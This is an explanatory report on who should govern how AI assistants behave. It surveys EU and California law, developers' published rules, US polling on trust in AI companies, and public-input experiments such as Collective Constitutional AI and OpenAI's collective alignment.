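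Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. It doesn't entitle them to a different decision. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment or credit and those intended to influence votes. A general assistant isn't intended to influence votes, so it falls outside that last category even if it does influence them. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

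As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed having the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. That could make developers harder to challenge in court if the certifiers were lax. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct, but not a way for the teacher to complain about a slanted answer.

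| Law or bill | What a person can challenge | Does it reach ordinary answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, Article 21 | Use of his personal data | Only where his data shapes them |
| Data protection, Article 22 | Automated decisions that significantly affect him | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Platforms' decisions about users' content and accounts | No |
| Digital Services Act, duties of the largest services | Nothing directly; officials, auditors and researchers investigate | Yes when ChatGPT searches, otherwise unsettled |
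| AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | Only in extreme cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Lack of an explanation for a high-risk decision | No |
| SB 813 | Nothing directly | No |
| AB 1405 | An auditor's misconduct | No |

Most of these rights protect people from automated decisions about them. Lawmakers had good reason to start there, since being refused a loan does more obvious harm than reading a one-sided answer. A right to contest what an assistant tells all its users would be a new kind of right, more like a complaint against a broadcaster than an appeal against a bank's decision.

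### What the published rules promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further in writing than any of these laws requires. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions, avoid loaded terms and generally keep its opinions on those questions to itself. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the test Benn and Lazar proposed for advertising.

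Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly. Anthropic's own power over Claude's users is fairly open, since anyone can read the constitution. It is less well checked, because no court or electorate reviews what the company writes there.

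Anthropic justifies having the final say over how Claude is trained and corrected on the grounds that current laws and norms make it the responsible party. It doesn't claim any special wisdom. This is candid, but Anthropic comes close to saying that it decides because nobody has arranged for anyone else to. In Lazar's terms, Anthropic holds this power by the community's leave.

OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about slant. It also states that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, and rules out using OpenAI's models to manipulate people on a mass scale or erode civic participation. It says less about what would entitle OpenAI itself to shape the behaviour of an assistant with more than a billion users.

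Publishing these rules lets the teacher quote the sentence about selective emphasis, a journalist test whether the model follows it, and employees object when a product breaks it. It also partly meets Lazar's publicity requirement. But publishing a rule doesn't by itself bind the company. OpenAI wrote the rule, decides what it means, and can delete it at any time. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but both documents describe aims that the models sometimes miss, so a slanted answer wouldn't prove deception.

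California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't cover a model's slant, tone or caution about resigning. A legislature could take the same approach to contested questions by letting each developer choose its own rules and holding it accountable for breaking them.

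### Scores, evaluators and an accord

Outsiders can judge a developer's compliance only if they know what happens inside the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclosed about their data, models and effects. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Because the index rewards disclosure, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a developer considers the complaints it receives.

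In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see instructions and test results that users never see. But Amodei was writing about the pace and danger of AI development, so the evaluators may never examine how an assistant talks about reactors or jobs. How much they would help people challenge a developer's decisions would depend on whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove them.

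Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may improve management, but it gives users no place to complain and no remedy.

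### Contestation alongside consultation

Companies that want their rules to look democratic usually consult people, for example by inviting a group to discuss or vote on principles. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that this isn't enough, because the company still chooses who takes part, what they discuss and which recommendations are feasible. It may leave out questions that threaten its revenue. A consensus can also hide the views of people who lost the argument or were never included.

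Challenging a decision lets people raise issues that the organisers of a consultation left out. People don't have to agree first on what the public interest is, which Cohen and Suzor think will always be open to dispute, and the prospect of a challenge gives those in power a reason to listen beforehand. Challenges seem especially useful against residual influence. A panel that met in spring couldn't have discussed a slant that appeared in an autumn update, but someone who noticed it in October could challenge it. Cohen and Suzor don't want challenges to replace consultation. A challenger can show that a rule is bad without having a better one, and people still have to work out the new rule together.

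They set out three conditions for public contestation: people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and information must come from sources the company doesn't control.

The teacher's file shows why organising matters. If a coin toss decided whether each answer put risks or benefits first, 31 or more of the 40 would put risks first only about once in 3,000 tries, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But all the answers come from one account, and ChatGPT may have been responding to his wording or to what it remembered about him. A consumer association could have 1,000 members ask the question from accounts with memory switched off, and then complain on behalf of all of them. Appeals procedures rarely allow group complaints, as Cohen and Suzor point out, because they treat each complaint as a private matter between one user and the company.

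Group lawsuits are also difficult, because courts often require a concrete injury and a broken rule, and companies take on few obligations in their terms of service. Letting more people sue wouldn't help much without a rule about slant for courts to apply.

Cohen and Suzor discuss OpenAI's attempt to divide power by having a non-profit board supervise its business. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. The board had the formal power to remove him but gave no clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to the people whose support it needed. Cohen and Suzor prefer many partly independent checks, such as auditors, safety staff with professional duties and large customers, to one body with a veto. They don't want companies to be able to dismiss such people at will. Google closed its AI ethics board after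 employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter's safety council disappeared when the company changed hands.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows several of these checks working together. People brought the class action, complained to the department and campaigned on social media, and a whistleblower helped start the press coverage. An ombudsman, several Senate committees and finally a royal commission investigated. Any one of these might have failed alone. But Robodebt's victims had received a letter demanding money, whereas people who get a slanted answer from an AI usually don't know they have anything to complain about.

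### Cost, capture and contradictory complaints

A company with more than a billion users could drown in complaints. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users complained about slant once a year, and each complaint took half an hour:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 complaints

120,000 × 0.5 hours = 60,000 hours, or about 35 full-time staff

These rates are invented, and testing a model properly takes longer than reading a letter. But OpenAI could afford many times that number of staff, and one investigation could settle thousands of similar complaints. A small developer would find the duty harder to meet, which is a reason to make it depend on size, as the Digital Services Act does with its threshold. DuckDuckGo's assistant, Duck.ai, has about 0.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*.

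A more serious objection is that companies may capture the body that is supposed to check them, because they know the most about their systems and can pay people to attend every hearing. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. These interviews show that informed people worry about capture, but they don't measure how often it happens. Organised users can also capture a procedure. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected groups learned to exploit the rules. Similarly, an energy company could easily recruit 1,000 people to complain that ChatGPT is unfair to nuclear power.

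Complaints will also contradict each other. The teacher's neighbour may read the same 40 answers and think them far too kind to the nuclear industry. Neither can simply get his way, and researchers disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. A reviewer could sometimes find a remedy that doesn't take sides. For example, OpenAI could vary the order of risks and benefits, or tell users that its answers tend to begin with the risks. Varying the order wouldn't work for every subject, since answers about the Earth's shape shouldn't begin with the case for a flat Earth half the time.

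The most serious danger is that governments will use a power to correct slant to impose their own. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were free of what his administration regarded as ideological bias. This puts commercial pressure on companies, though it doesn't govern what they offer the public. European authorities seem to have been restrained so far, at least through formal channels. In its letter covering 2025, OpenAI reported no orders from member states under the Digital Services Act, but that figure wouldn't include cases where a company gave in to informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call.

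This argument is strong against letting ministers decide what an assistant should say about nuclear power, but weaker against an independent tribunal that asks only whether a developer has kept its own published rule. The tribunal couldn't give the developer a mandate, because the developer would still write the rule, and a cautious developer might respond by publishing one too vague to break. The judges would also have to decide what counts as selective emphasis, which is partly a political question. They could at least make OpenAI produce the evidence, hear the neighbour as well as the teacher, and publish their reasons so that others could criticise them.

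## Surveys and public consultations on who should decide how AI behaves

Whether an assistant's emphasis is fair is partly a political question, so it matters whom the public would trust to answer it. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2026, but most concerned AI in general rather than how an assistant words its advice. The polls measure perceived legitimacy.

### What Americans told pollsters

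Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May survey that asked registered voters which of eight big technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Of these voters, 59% chose none of them or weren't sure. Google came first with 10%, though 54% of the same voters picked it as the leader in online search, so the distrust seems to be more about AI than about large companies. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion and benefits if companies think they have a trust problem, but its result is consistent with Quinnipiac's.

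Americans agree much more about restraining AI companies than about who should restrain them. The poll closest to that second question was a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. They tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) covers an earlier YouGov survey on whether government policy would work. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll on the speed of development.

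| Subject of the question | Who answered (all in the United States) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What AI companies should do about the pace of development | Adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
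| More federal regulation | 1,566 registered voters, May 2026 (Veleonis) | 58% in favour |
| Trust in Congress to regulate AI responsibly | 1,566 registered voters, May 2026 (Veleonis) | 83% distrust it |
| Whether government policy will make sure people use AI appropriately | 2,064 adults, May 2026 (CBS News) | Two-thirds say certainly or probably not |
| The speed of AI development | Adults, October 2026 (Scripps News) | 64% say too fast |

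Support for regulation depends a lot on how the question is worded. Few people object to "independent" or "safety", but many distrust the "federal" government. That probably explains much of the gap between 86% and 58%, though the two polls also covered different populations at different times. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. However, someone has to appoint those experts, and voters can't remove them.

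Congress has the right to pass laws even when the public distrusts it, and being popular wouldn't give a company that right. These polls show that a developer can't claim the public has endorsed its power, but they don't show whom the public would endorse instead. A more useful poll would describe a particular choice, such as how cautious an assistant should be with people considering quitting their jobs, and ask whether the company, the user, a regulator or a panel of citizens should make it.

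### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

Many Americans use a technology whose makers they don't trust. In the Veleonis survey, 60% said they used AI tools rarely or never, which leaves at most 40% who use them more often. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. If both figures held for the same population, and everyone who trusted the leaders were a regular user, there would still be regular users who didn't trust them:

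40% − 24% = 16% of the population, or two regular users in five

The real number could be much higher. This is only a rough calculation, because the polls differed in date, population and wording.

CBS News notes that younger people say they use AI more and understand it better. But in an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). So heavier use doesn't seem to have made young people more approving, but they may have other reasons for pessimism, such as looking for a first job, and the young people who use AI most may not be the ones who dislike it.

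The same poll found that 57% of all adults thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally, so some people must have thought both. These views are consistent, just as a commuter can believe that the city has too many cars and still drive, because leaving her own car at home wouldn't clear the roads. On this explanation, people use AI because the benefits to them are worth it, and they object to effects they can't prevent by giving it up.

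Convenience could explain the same figures, since telling a pollster that one distrusts Sam Altman takes seconds, while moving a year of conversations to another assistant takes an evening. Other people may depend on AI because their employer requires it or because they can't easily break the habit. In the October poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews in 159 countries, quotes an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts but fears they are losing the ability to read unaided. All the interviewees already used Claude, so the interviews illustrate mixed feelings but don't show how common they are.

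Users may keep using an assistant because they think the benefits are worth it, which is the explanation a developer would naturally prefer, but that judgement is about whether to use the product, not who should write its rules. A pollster could learn more by asking regular users whether they would accept an equally good assistant that followed an outside body's rules, if someone else handled the switch. Those who kept their present assistant only for convenience should have little reason to refuse.

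### Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can ask people to help write its rules, rather than asking whether they trust it. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they turned the public's suggestions into a list of principles and trained a model on it.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its software didn't track. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented Americans who had heard of the technology better than everyone it might affect.

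Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a consultation in which participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted for or against short statements, or passed, on the website Polis. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

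The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that a model can't report anything just because its constitution tells it to. That is technically reasonable, but it means the organisers also decided which of the public's wishes counted as possible.

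To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two groups that voted in similar ways, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by that in the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one supported a statement, about 78% of all participants would support it, but it would fail because its score would be 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39. A statement that 86% of each group supported would pass, with a score of 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description fits people outvoted within their own group, but the smaller group as a whole could block statements the larger one wanted.

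The researchers set the threshold only to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that the training would be more likely to work and they could compare the results. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports 75 principles in the public version and 58 in the company's.

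Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others.

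Unlike poll respondents, the participants influenced a real model. But they did so in an experiment where researchers wrote the instructions, removed statements and chose the cut-off, and the design did not require Anthropic to use the result in Claude.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before publishing its February 2025 Model Spec. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller exercise with roughly 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States.

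OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons, but they didn't write rules or comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had a model read the Model Spec and rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

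If OpenAI measured the 80% agreement by comparing answers two at a time, random rankings would agree half the time, so the result would be good but less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the written rules.

Participants and the Model Spec disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary on a software vendor's website, reproduces one of them, which clarified that the assistant may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to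 manipulate them.

According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI turned down the proposal because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, saying that the safeguards needed more work. OpenAI made the final decision on every proposal through an internal review. It didn't check with the participants that its proposed rules matched what they had meant.

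OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. Participants judged each reply as a user might, and a user may well want a leaflet aimed at her neighbour. But the neighbour and everyone else affected by the election result would bear the risk. A panel that discussed the effect on elections might have changed its mind, and OpenAI itself says that participants needed more context and time to deliberate. OpenAI may have made the right decision, but the people it affected had no vote on it.

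In March 2026 OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it was investing in.

### From random samples to invited guests

Anthropic's later consultations relied more on people it chose. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outsiders, including two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. One reviewer, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution in the legal sense, one "flowing from the governed". Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

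Experts can notice problems that a member of the public voting on 30 statements would miss. But Anthropic selected the experts, and a priest or rabbi doesn't necessarily speak for other believers. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also worried in Scientific American that religious language around AI can make honest conversation harder and help company leaders inspire obedience.

### When approval comes from habit

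If trust in AI companies doubled by 2030, the companies could take this as a sign that they had earned it. The increase could also come from what Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness, in which people get used to an institution and stop questioning it. Approval could then rise even if the companies explained no more than before, answered to nobody new and kept the same control over their assistants.

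Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems are especially likely to win public approval they don't deserve. Computers look objective, large amounts of data make a decision seem better founded, and trade secrecy keeps the public from checking. When a system is part of a platform people already rely on, their familiarity with both may increase their approval. Public approval can also be badly wrong without these influences. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until people found out what they were doing.

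So far, the American polls don't show approval rising with familiarity. Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September 2026 in how many people expected AI to do them more harm than good. But people can complain about AI companies in general without ever questioning the assistant they use every day, and embeddedness would matter most in their attitudes to that assistant. Researchers could look for this effect by adapting Benn and Lazar's disclosure test. They would follow the same people over several years, then show some of them how their assistant had been steering them and see whether their approval fell.

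Stone and Mittelstadt consider public opinion a rough guide to whether a power is rightful, and a useful means of pressure, as Nike and Apple found when campaigners attacked their use of sweatshop labour. Ignoring public opinion would also leave the judgement to people at least as familiar with the technology, such as developers' employees, who use it all day and depend on it for their salaries.

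If habit pushes people towards approval, their disapproval is harder to dismiss than their approval. A user who has relied on an assistant for two years and still thinks its maker has too much power holds that opinion despite the habit. But some of the distrust may concern unemployment rather than the right to set rules. In the September CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

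### Participation without power

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that inviting people to take part changes little if the company can ignore or exclude them. It uses the ladder of participation, a scale Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a plan. In the middle, they consult people but give their views little weight, which Arnstein called tokenism. At the top, people share control over the agenda and the final decision, or hold it themselves. Collective Constitutional AI and collective alignment belong somewhere in the middle, since participants affected the outcome but couldn't make the companies adopt their views.

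Like the republican philosophers, Maas and Moreno Inglés object to depending on someone else's goodwill, because a company can decide not to hold another consultation. They propose that the law require an independent person in the design process to advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the answers. People who took part could then challenge a developer that had misused their contribution. Participants would also need the option of refusing a system altogether, which consultations seldom offer.

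They think legal rights won't be enough while a few corporations own the computing power that AI requires, so they suggest exploring other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives and bodies under local or national public control. But they concede that there is no clear plan for getting there, and the cost of training a leading model would be a serious obstacle for any cooperative.

According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich objects that participation takes money and time and may lead to worse decisions. They accept that it takes money and time, and want representative groups to take part instead of everyone. Rose, who works for IBM, is more hopeful about consultation. He argues that companies and governments should use public concern to shape AI, because this would bring the technology closer to what people expect and make them more willing to adopt it. He also thinks AI could help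 collect and make sense of far more opinions than was possible before.

Public advice can be useful even when the company doesn't have to follow it. The public's constitution produced a less biased model than Anthropic's did, and the model was no worse at the other tasks tested. OpenAI's participants helped it find ambiguous passages in the Model Spec. A random sample also has an advantage over open complaints, because an energy company can't fill it with its supporters. These results are modest, though. Huang and colleagues compared the public's constitution with only one company's, so they can't show whether a panel of experts, or another thousand people, would have done as well. Maas and Moreno Inglés could also welcome a more accurate or less biased assistant as a benefit to users and still object that the company decides whether to listen.

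*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The US government would then make some of its contracts available only to developers whose models followed one of the three. Developers would not have to comply, but few would want to lose the government's business.

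This would be harder to ignore than a survey, but a developer could still train one model for the government and another for everybody else, and the woman who asked about her job would use the second. Frazier expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the council's standard, which might make separate versions less attractive. The council would also choose among documents drafted by others, including the companies, and rely on training materials prepared by experts in government and industry.

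### One country's sample and the rest of the world

The main problem with OpenAI's sample is that it wasn't a random sample of the world's population. All the participants read English, and a third of them lived in one country. The other 18 countries had about 37 participants each on average, so the margin of error for each country would have been around 16 percentage points even if OpenAI had picked those participants at random. OpenAI lists the sample's small size relative to the world's population as a limitation, but a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points whether the population is a city or the whole world.

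Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al.) avoided this problem by deliberately asking only Americans and saying so, instead of presenting their values as universal. That was honest, but if Anthropic had used the result in Claude worldwide, people in France or Kenya would have had no say in rules that affected them.

Even a perfect sample of humanity, or of one country, couldn't by itself authorise rules for the people it represents. It would show what they think, but a pollster who interviews 1,000 voters can't appoint a president on their behalf. Someone has to give the sample authority, as a parliament does when it sets up a citizens' assembly and promises to act on its findings.

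In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. She is concerned with how fast companies develop powerful AI, but such an assembly could also consider how AI assistants behave. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Independence would protect an assembly from pressure, but it would depend on those same companies and governments to carry out its decisions.

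Some rules can vary by country. OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several defaults reflecting different values. A French assembly could then decide how ChatGPT introduces the topic of nuclear power to users in France, and the retired teacher in Lyon could still choose a different setting. A minority in each country would get a default it disliked, and some governments would use national defaults to promote their own views. But rules against helping people make a bomb have to apply everywhere, because someone could get the instructions in one country and use them in another.
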